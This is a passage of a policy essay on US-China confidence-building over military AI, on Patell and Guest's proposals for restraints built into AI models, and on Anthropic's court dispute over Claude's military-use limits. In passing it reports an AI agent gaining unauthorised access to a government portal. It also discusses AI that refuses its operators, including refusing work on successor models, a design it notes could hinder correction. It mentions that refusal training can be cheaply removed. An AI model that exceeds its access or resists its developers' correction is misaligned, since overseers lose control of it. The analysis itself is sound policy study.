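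The shared pledge made in Lima covers only a leader's decision, while the 2022 statement also covers the information on which the leader decides. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm. Under the Lima wording, a state could replace an officer like Petrov with an AI as long as a person still gave the order to fire.

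China had its own worries about military AI, so the order of the pledges does not prove that the Western example persuaded it. In a 2021 position paper, China warned that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). The earlier pledge probably made agreement easier by showing Beijing that Washington had already accepted the same limit.

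Little followed the Lima pledge at first. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes it as still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries, and says the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of American government.

### The September texts

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue between their governments, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. China's commerce ministry said the first session took place in September as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, after which each government published its own list of results. The American wording below comes from ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China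 Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and the Chinese wording from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
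| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence", so the two texts probably mean the same thing. The White House said that both sides had agreed to use the term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. A government that did not want to report an incident involving an ordinary AI system could exploit the difference in wording, though it would look foolish.

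The vagueness about incidents matters more. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has explained which events would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. If the portal had been Chinese, neither text would have made clear whether Washington had to report it.

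Xinhua also reports that the two countries' armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum may matter more for war than a dialogue that began in trade talks, because armed forces control the weapons.

### Bessent's account of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing two different rules. He said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" and that no major operation should start without human involvement. Only the first, broader rule would clearly cover a drone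 choosing a single target.

According to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but the account does not mention military action. He had said much the same in September. China has endorsed human control in general and in nuclear decisions, but Bessent is the only source for its agreement to the rule about major military operations. He may be reporting a private conversation accurately, but China has published no statement about such operations that other governments could hold it to.

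It is unclear whether the exchange planned for November took place. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported on 11 November a speech in which Bessent said that the dialogue had begun and that the two governments were still setting up the channel. He expected them to discuss how to test advanced models and keep "human judgment firmly in command". Press accounts of the Shenzhen summit describe the presidents talking about AI but do not mention a separate meeting of officials. Neither September text specifies who must attend an exchange, so the governments could count the presidents' conversation as the exchange.

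### Confidence-building measures

Arms control limits which weapons states may have or how they may use them, often with a way to check compliance. Confidence-building measures, such as hotlines and advance notice of exercises, are meant to make a rival's conduct easier to understand without limiting weapons. Their purpose is to prevent wars that start by accident or misunderstanding.

Lonergan puts the dialogue and channel between the United States and China in this category. They do not restrain either country's AI or change the balance of power between them, and they have no enforcement or verification. She takes the idea from Cold War practice, where rivals used voluntary measures to reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation. She thinks this history is somewhat useful for understanding AI, though today's rivalry and technology bring new difficulties and opportunities.

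The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, when messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive. A closer precedent for the new channel is their 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents. Each country promised to guard its nuclear weapons against accidental or unauthorised use, and to tell the other at once about any unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation. Unlike the September texts, the agreement listed the events that required a message.

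A channel also fails if one side doesn't answer. China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Godek and Elmgren argue in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* that talks can last if officials meet regularly, keep to a narrow subject and see some practical value in them. They want a standing dialogue on AI incidents that applies lessons from the two militaries' maritime talks, which began in 1998. The persistence of those talks is encouraging, but they have not been reliable, because China suspended them for well over a year after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022.

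### Why both sides could accept human control

A government that lets a machine launch nuclear weapons may get a war it did not want. It therefore has a reason to keep humans in control of launches whatever its rival does, so this restraint can be worthwhile without reciprocal adoption.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that A faces a 0.2 per cent chance each year of a deliberate nuclear attack. Letting an AI launch its missiles would make retaliation more certain and halve that chance to 0.1 per cent. But the AI would add a 0.5 per cent chance of launching by mistake, and B's AI would do the same if B automated too. A's yearly chance of nuclear war, adding these small risks together, is then:

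| | B keeps people in control | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps people in control | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| A automates | 0.6% | 1.1% |

In both columns, A is safer if it keeps people in control, so it does not need B to promise the same. A would still like that promise, because B's restraint lowers A's risk by 0.5 points. Each side can therefore act first without making itself less safe, and has a good reason to ask the other to follow.

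The answer changes if A thinks an attack is much more likely. Suppose A puts the yearly chance at 2 per cent and automation again halves it. Automating then lowers the total risk from 2 to 1.5 per cent, even counting the risk of a mistake. A state might reason this way if it expected a surprise strike to kill its leaders before they could order retaliation. China has more reason to fear such a strike than the United States because its arsenal is smaller. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts it at just over 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. China therefore gives up a little more under the Lima pledge than it appears to.

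Reciprocity matters more in conventional war than in the nuclear case because waiting for human approval can put a force at a disadvantage. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide and act faster than an enemy. If a ship's crew must approve each shot at incoming missiles, the ship may be sunk during the delay. A commander would be reluctant to accept that delay unless the enemy accepted it too.

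Bessent's narrower rule avoids most of this problem. Armies prepare major operations for days or months, so a president can approve one without delaying it. Speed helps mainly in the thousands of smaller decisions that follow, which the rule would not cover. Both governments could accept the rule because they were going to reserve the decision to launch for their leaders anyway.

The Toda Peace Institute's *Toward A 'Reassurance Spiral' in US-China Relations* recommends unilateral steps of this kind, which require little sacrifice at home and serve the initiating state's own interests. They are the easiest steps to take and to copy, but by Kydd's standard they are poor signals, since a hostile government would take them too. For example, an American president who planned to attack China would still want to decide personally when to do it.

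### Is it cheap talk?

A sceptic could say that the two countries have agreed only on wording. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* notes that neither government has publicly explained how the Shenzhen understanding would work or be monitored. They have not defined a major operation or explained what a person must do to count as involved. An officer who presses "approve" forty times an hour without reading the target files is involved in a sense. Liao warns that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless clear limits reserve some decisions for people.

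Even if the terms were well defined, military secrecy would make the pledges hard to verify, because an inspector would need to see how orders travel from a leader to a missile crew.

These objections weaken the Shenzhen understanding more than the nuclear pledge. A government has little incentive to break a promise to control its own nuclear weapons, so the promise can be believable without inspectors, although it isn't evidence that the government is peaceful. A rule for conventional forces needs definitions and some checking as soon as it slows either side down. Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* describes a range of possible measures, from mutual statements to binding agreements, and the two countries are still close to the mutual-statement end.

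Vague pledges can be modestly useful inside a government. A Chinese or American officer who opposes automating part of the nuclear command system can now cite his own president's pledge, though this helps only if the president wants it cited. The two governments could also make progress by starting with a different subject. Xiao Qian, writing for Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, thinks early cooperation would be easiest on stopping non-state groups from misusing AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, where the two governments' interests overlap most clearly.

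### Russia

Russia joined neither the 2022 nor the 2024 pledge and appears to have made no equivalent public commitment about AI and nuclear launches. Dean had invited both China and Russia to follow the Western example, and only China has done so.

Russia also has the best-known system for automating part of a nuclear response. The Soviet Union built Perimeter in the 1980s to pass on launch orders if an attack killed its leaders. By most accounts, duty officers still had to take the final step. A Russian commander said in 2011 that the system was on alert. A government that values such a system may dislike a pledge that invites questions about it, even if a person remains involved.

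Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), the three repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date for it. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply. Hilotin's *'No winners in nuclear war'* (2026) reports that they also pledged closer cooperation on AI, but the summary in Financial Express' *Nuclear risks, supply of petroleum* does not mention this. A general promise to cooperate would still fall well short of the Lima pledge. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, had expired in February.

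### A person can still order an invasion

Human control guards against a war that no leader chose. A Russian promise to keep people in command of every major operation would not have prevented the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, because Putin chose to invade. The Lima pledge also does not rule out a nuclear first strike ordered by a person.

State A's restraint guards against the opposite danger, an unlawful order from the person in charge, which its AI would refuse. Bessent's rule allows that refusal, because an AI that refuses to plan an invasion has not launched anything without a human. Xi's broader wording better supports the complaint that an AI that refuses orders weakens the chain of command. If State A wants both restraints, it should define human control as a person's power to stop an attack, so that the pledge does not also require the AI to help start one.

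## Restraints one state builds into its own AI

A person in command can still order an invasion, so a frightened rival wants to know what that person intends and whether the AI would help. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure its rivals on both points without waiting for anything in return.

Patell and Guest consider a larger threat than an ordinary invasion. They imagine that the United States gets AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks well before any other country does. Some strategists think this would give it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could get its way against every rival and keep that position indefinitely. A government with such an advantage could threaten another country's survival, which Patell and Guest call "trampling". By restraint they mean a decision not to trample other countries even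 if it became easy. A restraint on aggression covers much more, since even a blockade can be aggression, but proving either kind of restraint raises many of the same problems.

### Why a state would restrain itself alone

Patell and Guest argue that it is in the United States' own interest to calm its rivals. If Chinese leaders believed that American AI would soon put their country at Washington's mercy, they might start a war to stop the Americans from building it. Even if the United States won that war, it would probably suffer terribly. Patell and Guest point out that the United States sometimes designed its Cold War nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war.

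A decisive advantage may not be possible, because the state that held it would have to be safe from unacceptable retaliation. But rivals may still act on a mistaken belief about another state's power. For example, Google DeepMind, a private company, built AlphaGo, a program that mastered the board game Go. Chinese military researchers treated the company's achievements as an extension of American state power.

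As in Schelling's spiral of fear, State A can therefore benefit from a restraint that State B believes in but never adopts.

### What the United States could put at stake

Patell and Guest discuss five mechanisms. The first four in the table are costly signals, which differ in when the state pays.

| Mechanism | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | The state pays only if it breaks its promise | A public vow that voters and allies can hold it to |
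| Sunk costs | It pays at once, whatever it does later | The expense of mobilising troops |
| Instalment costs | It pays later, whatever it does | The upkeep of a foreign base |
| Reducible costs | It pays at once but recovers the cost if it keeps its promise | A deposit with a third party |
| Foreclosure guarantees | It gives up the ability to break its promise | AI that cannot or will not help to trample a rival |

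Sunk costs are a poor way to signal restraint, as an example based on their model shows. Suppose a preventive war would cost the United States 10, and trampling its rival would be worth 20 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. The rival attacks unless the United States first spends some amount to show goodwill. An aggressive government that avoids the war then tramples the rival.

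| Amount spent | Restrained government spends | Restrained government refuses | Aggressive government spends | Aggressive government refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −5 | −10 | 15 | −10 |
| 15 | −15 | −10 | 5 | −10 |
| 35 | −35 | −10 | −15 | −10 |

If the price is 5, both governments pay it and the rival cannot tell them apart. The restrained government gives up at 10 because it would rather fight the war, but the aggressive one keeps paying up to 30 because it expects to profit later. Patell and Guest prove that no price in their model separates restrained governments from aggressive ones, because an aggressive government has more to gain from looking restrained. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

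Kydd's reassurance model gives more reason for hope than Patell and Guest's because a hostile state in Kydd's model loses an immediate gain when it makes a concession. In Patell and Guest's model, an aggressive government has nothing to exploit until its AI is ready, so it loses nothing by waiting.

Their proof also assumes that both kinds of government lose the same amount by sending the signal. That is true of burning money but not of giving up what only an invader needs, such as the river-crossing units that Gorbachev withdrew from Eastern Europe. State A should therefore look for a signal that would make a later attack harder, even if a peaceful government would lose little by sending it.

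Tying hands can work in the model because the penalty falls only on a government that breaks its word. If the penalty is at least 20, even the aggressive government gains nothing by trampling anyone, so the rival doesn't need to know whether it faces that government. A penalty that large is hard to find. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States benefits. Other governments usually punish a cheat in later dealings, but a state with overwhelming power may no longer need them. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, since even a dominant country might prefer to be admired, but it would probably be too small.

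A deposit creates a more concrete penalty. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host would seize or destroy them if the United States committed aggression against a rival. Because the United States could use the chips all along, nobody would have to decide when to return them. But it might try to take them back by force, and nobody knows how large a deposit would be enough. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to agree to anything like this today.

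### Growing power and changing intentions

Patell and Guest call one obstacle the power shift problem. The United States has to make its promise credible now, but the promise will be tested later, when the country is much stronger. A deposit of 25 deters a government that values domination at 20, but not if better AI raises that value to 60. AI could also make the economy grow so much that a deposit that is huge today would seem trivial.

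The other obstacle, which they call the type shift problem, is that intentions change. Leaders cannot bind their successors, as Jervis pointed out, and may themselves become more aggressive once domination is within reach. Suppose the rival would lose 10 from a preventive war and 100 from being trampled. In their model, it then holds back only if it puts the chance of a restrained government turning aggressive at 10 per cent or less. If each American election carried a 4 per cent chance of such a change, the rival could tolerate two elections (about 8 per cent in total) but not three (nearly 12 per cent).

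Patell and Guest apply this formula to tying hands, but it doesn't quite fit. In their model of tying hands, the penalty is already large enough to stop an aggressive government, so it would stop a newly aggressive one too. A change of leaders matters only if the new ones value domination at more than the penalty. That can easily happen, so a state should set the penalty high enough to stop the worst government it can imagine electing.

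### Taking the option away

A foreclosure guarantee would solve both problems, because a state that cannot trample its rivals won't do so however powerful or aggressive it becomes. The United States could build AI that lacks dangerous abilities, such as designing new kinds of weapons. Or, like State A, it could build AI that has these abilities but refuses to use them to trample rivals, even when its operator asks.

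Neither kind is a guarantee yet. Trained refusals are fragile, and a model that only helps with ordinary science may still produce a discovery that someone else turns into a weapon. A restrained model could also help to build an unrestrained successor, unless it refused to work on any model without the same restraint. Patell and Guest consider such a refusal difficult to build in, and also risky because developers need to be able to correct a model whose goals turn out to be wrong.

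"Active shields", an idea of the engineer Eric Drexler, would be weapons with built-in limits on offensive use. A shield might, for example, fire only after an enemy had attacked. Armed forces already lock some nuclear weapons with permissive action links, which prevent anyone from firing them without authorisation. An active shield would restrain the whole government rather than just individuals.

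State B, or State A's own generals, could deceive an active shield just as they could deceive State A's AI. If the two states negotiated the test together, each would push for a version it secretly knew how to fool. Patell and Guest see more promise in a geographical limit, such as a missile that disables itself when it enters a rival's airspace, because a machine can determine its location more easily than it can determine who started a war. The limit would be a serious drawback for State A, because it would also rule out using the missile for a lawful counter-attack in B's airspace.

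Even a perfect restraint in state A's AI reassures its rival, state B, only if it covers enough of A's arsenal. B would still fear the weapons without that restraint and any replacements that A built in secret.

### Writing sovereignty into a model specification

A more modest proposal is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications. The United States has already pledged to respect sovereignty in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, a 1972 joint statement with China. Patell and Guest think the clause would send a signal even if American officials could get around it fairly easily.

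The proposal has been compared to treaty-following AI, the subject of Maas and Olasunkanmi's paper. A treaty-following agent would use computing time to check its plan against the treaty before acting. *Mind The Gap* describes this loop and criticises it because the underlying model is probabilistic. The model might therefore approve a plan in one run and reject the same plan in the next, which would be alarming in an army.

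Law-following AI is a broader restraint. O'Keefe and colleagues argued in 2025 that AI agents in high-stakes settings, especially government, should refuse to break core laws, such as those in the constitution and the criminal code, even when their principals order them to. They worried mainly that officials might use obedient AI agents against their own citizens.

The three rules would treat an order to invade a neighbour differently.

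| Rule | What the AI consults | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty clause | A principle in the developer's specification | It refuses, but may also refuse a lawful counter-attack on enemy soil unless the clause makes an exception |
| Treaty-following, using the UN Charter | The text of the treaty | It refuses unless it accepts a claim of self-defence under Article 51 |
| Law-following | Mainly the state's own constitutional and criminal law | It depends on the country: Germany has a crime of aggression in its domestic law and the United States does not |

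State A would do best to combine the second and third rules by putting the ban on aggression into its own criminal law. An official who removed the restraint to start a war would then be preparing a crime. An agent that followed the US Constitution might at least require the approval of Congress, but lawyers would dispute when that approval is necessary. In 2018, government lawyers decided that air strikes on Syria were not war in the constitutional sense.

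Patell and Guest would also strengthen Congress's role. They warn that such a law needs careful wording, citing an older war powers bill that defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. An AI-enabled first strike might not meet that definition, because it could involve no soldiers and last only an afternoon.

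### How a rule differs from a destroyed stockpile

Soviet officials claimed not to believe that the American germ weapons programme had ended, although reporters had watched the army destroy the stocks. A rival can observe much less when the restraint is a rule inside an AI. B would have to be convinced that the AI systems it knew about would refuse to help with an attack, and that A had no secret system that would help. To check for secret systems, inspectors might have to track large amounts of A's computing power.

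The rule is also far easier to reverse than the destruction of germ weapons, which a country can replace only with factories, trained staff and time. Patell and Guest note that anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. A successful inspection would therefore prove little about whether the rule was still in place a few days later. Even a carefully guarded override would not reassure a rival that suspected A of keeping a second copy without the rule.

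Patell and Guest suggest procedures that would slow removal: a public process for changing the specification, audits whenever someone removes the guarantee, and strict limits on who can use the altered model. These would make a secret change harder because more people would know about it, and a public change would warn B. But a government close to war might ignore its own procedures, and the warning might frighten B into attacking first.

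Spending money to make models obey their specifications would not by itself reassure rival states. Developers want obedient models anyway, so an aggressive government would spend just as much.

### Directive 3000.09

The United States has adopted one restraint on its own military AI without waiting for Russia or China to do the same. The Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. In February 2026, Patell and Guest still treated the directive as the department's policy on autonomy and suggested updating it to signal restraint.

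The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve each shot. It does require realistic testing and legal review, and senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some weapons are exempt from senior approval, including supervised systems that protect bases and ships from sudden attacks. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive senior approval, but not legal review, when there is an urgent military need.

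The department could adopt these rules alone because, like most of the REAIM principles, they benefit the armed forces that adopt them. The directive also let the department build any autonomous weapon its officials approved. It is therefore weak evidence that the United States would give up something useful while its rivals kept it.

The directive is public, which helps it serve as a signal to those rivals, but outsiders can't easily see how officials apply it, and the department can rewrite it without asking Congress. Patell and Guest add that a rewrite could backfire, because rivals might take it as a sign that the Americans had made a new breakthrough. The directive also doesn't cover the decision to start a war. An AI system that drafts invasion plans may not count as a weapon, and the directive would allow a president to launch a war of aggression with fully approved drones.

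### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, also restricted military use of its AI. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records the facts that both sides accept. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms for military users allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

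In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk, which would cut it off from military work, or invoke a law that could compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

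Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another supplier.

The department said it did not want to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited. In a statement quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. It objected to letting a supplier decide. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement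 from an institute that supports the department's position, Thayer (2026) argues that the armed forces face operational uncertainty if a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how an army fights. But the department could have protected that claim by buying from another supplier, and Anthropic never disputed that it could. The lawsuits are about whether the department could also punish Anthropic.

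### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had labelled Anthropic a risk under two separate laws, which Anthropic challenged in different courts.

| | District court in California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can create the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Winner | Anthropic, on most claims | The department, by two votes to one |

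In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and had denied the company a fair process. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, but it still said it could not trust Anthropic. Lin replied that the government's own conduct contradicted this, because Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security and his department had kept negotiating with the company after the ban.

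The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the department from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation, contrasting the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company with judicial interference during an active war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports.

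The case depended on the meaning of "otherwise manipulate". *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (The National Law Review) explains that § 4713 covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product or otherwise manipulate its design or operation. The majority held that Anthropic did the latter when it trained Claude not to perform certain tasks. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but ruled that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (*US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, ETV Bharat, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (*Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, Formosa Deportiva).

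The different wording of the two laws explains much of the disagreement, and the D.C. majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling. The rulings are harder to reconcile on free speech, since one court found retaliation and the other rejected the claim. The courts also described the restrictions differently. The California court called the limits on military use purely contractual and said Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used Claude. The D.C. majority focused on what the company trains into the model. Both descriptions can be accurate, because training and contract terms were separate safeguards.

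The department can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the ruling does not bar the rest of the government from using Claude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in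 three major cases since 2018.

### What the dispute means for State A

Anthropic's limits concerned surveillance and autonomy, not aggression. Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular military operation. Staff officers could have used Claude to help plan an unlawful invasion without breaking either limit, as long as people made the decisions to kill.

Anthropic acted alone, and the rivals that mattered were other American suppliers, not China. Hegseth said he had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. Anthropic therefore stood to lose business by keeping limits that its rivals didn't, and it told the D.C. Circuit that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts. It kept the limits anyway, but the department could still get AI without them, because a supplier's restraint lasts only until the government changes supplier.

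State A would therefore have to order the restraint itself. Under the D.C. majority's reading, an American supplier that chose on its own to train its model to refuse aggression might also be "manipulating" its product. If the department had asked for the refusal in the contract, it could hardly call that refusal a supply chain risk, though a later government could still change the contract.

The dispute also weakens the case for treating published specifications as signals. National security customers had a separate version of the model, Claude Gov, with different safeguards from the commercial one. When a public health agency found in 2025 that the commercial model refused some of its prompts, Anthropic worked with its partners to make the model usable for the agency's work. A rival who reads a company's public specification therefore can't assume that the military version follows it.

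### When one-sided restraint can be believed

In Patell and Guest's view, whether the United States can reassure a rival depends on how much the rival already fears it. If the rival is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it to trample others, they think the United States would struggle to reassure it. Doing so might take both major policy changes and technical breakthroughs.

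They expect rivals to be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible and whether the United States would get one, which makes it easier for American restraint to prevent an attack. For example, a rival might attack if it saw more than a 10 per cent chance that the United States would gain such an advantage and use it against the rival. If it sees a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will get one if so, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then use it, the combined chance is 15 per cent and the rival attacks. If American restraint lowers only the last figure to 30 per cent, the combined chance falls to 9 per cent and the rival waits. Had the rival been certain of the first two points, restraint would have had to lower the last figure to 10 per cent.

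The reassurance may also need to last only until the rival catches up or finds another source of strength. Patell and Guest think no single measure would be enough, but that a sovereignty clause, procedures that protect it, more power for Congress, and steady diplomacy might be enough together. They think governments should weigh this approach against alternatives, such as keeping AI capabilities balanced between countries or not building superintelligence at all, but they do not claim it is the best way to prevent a war.
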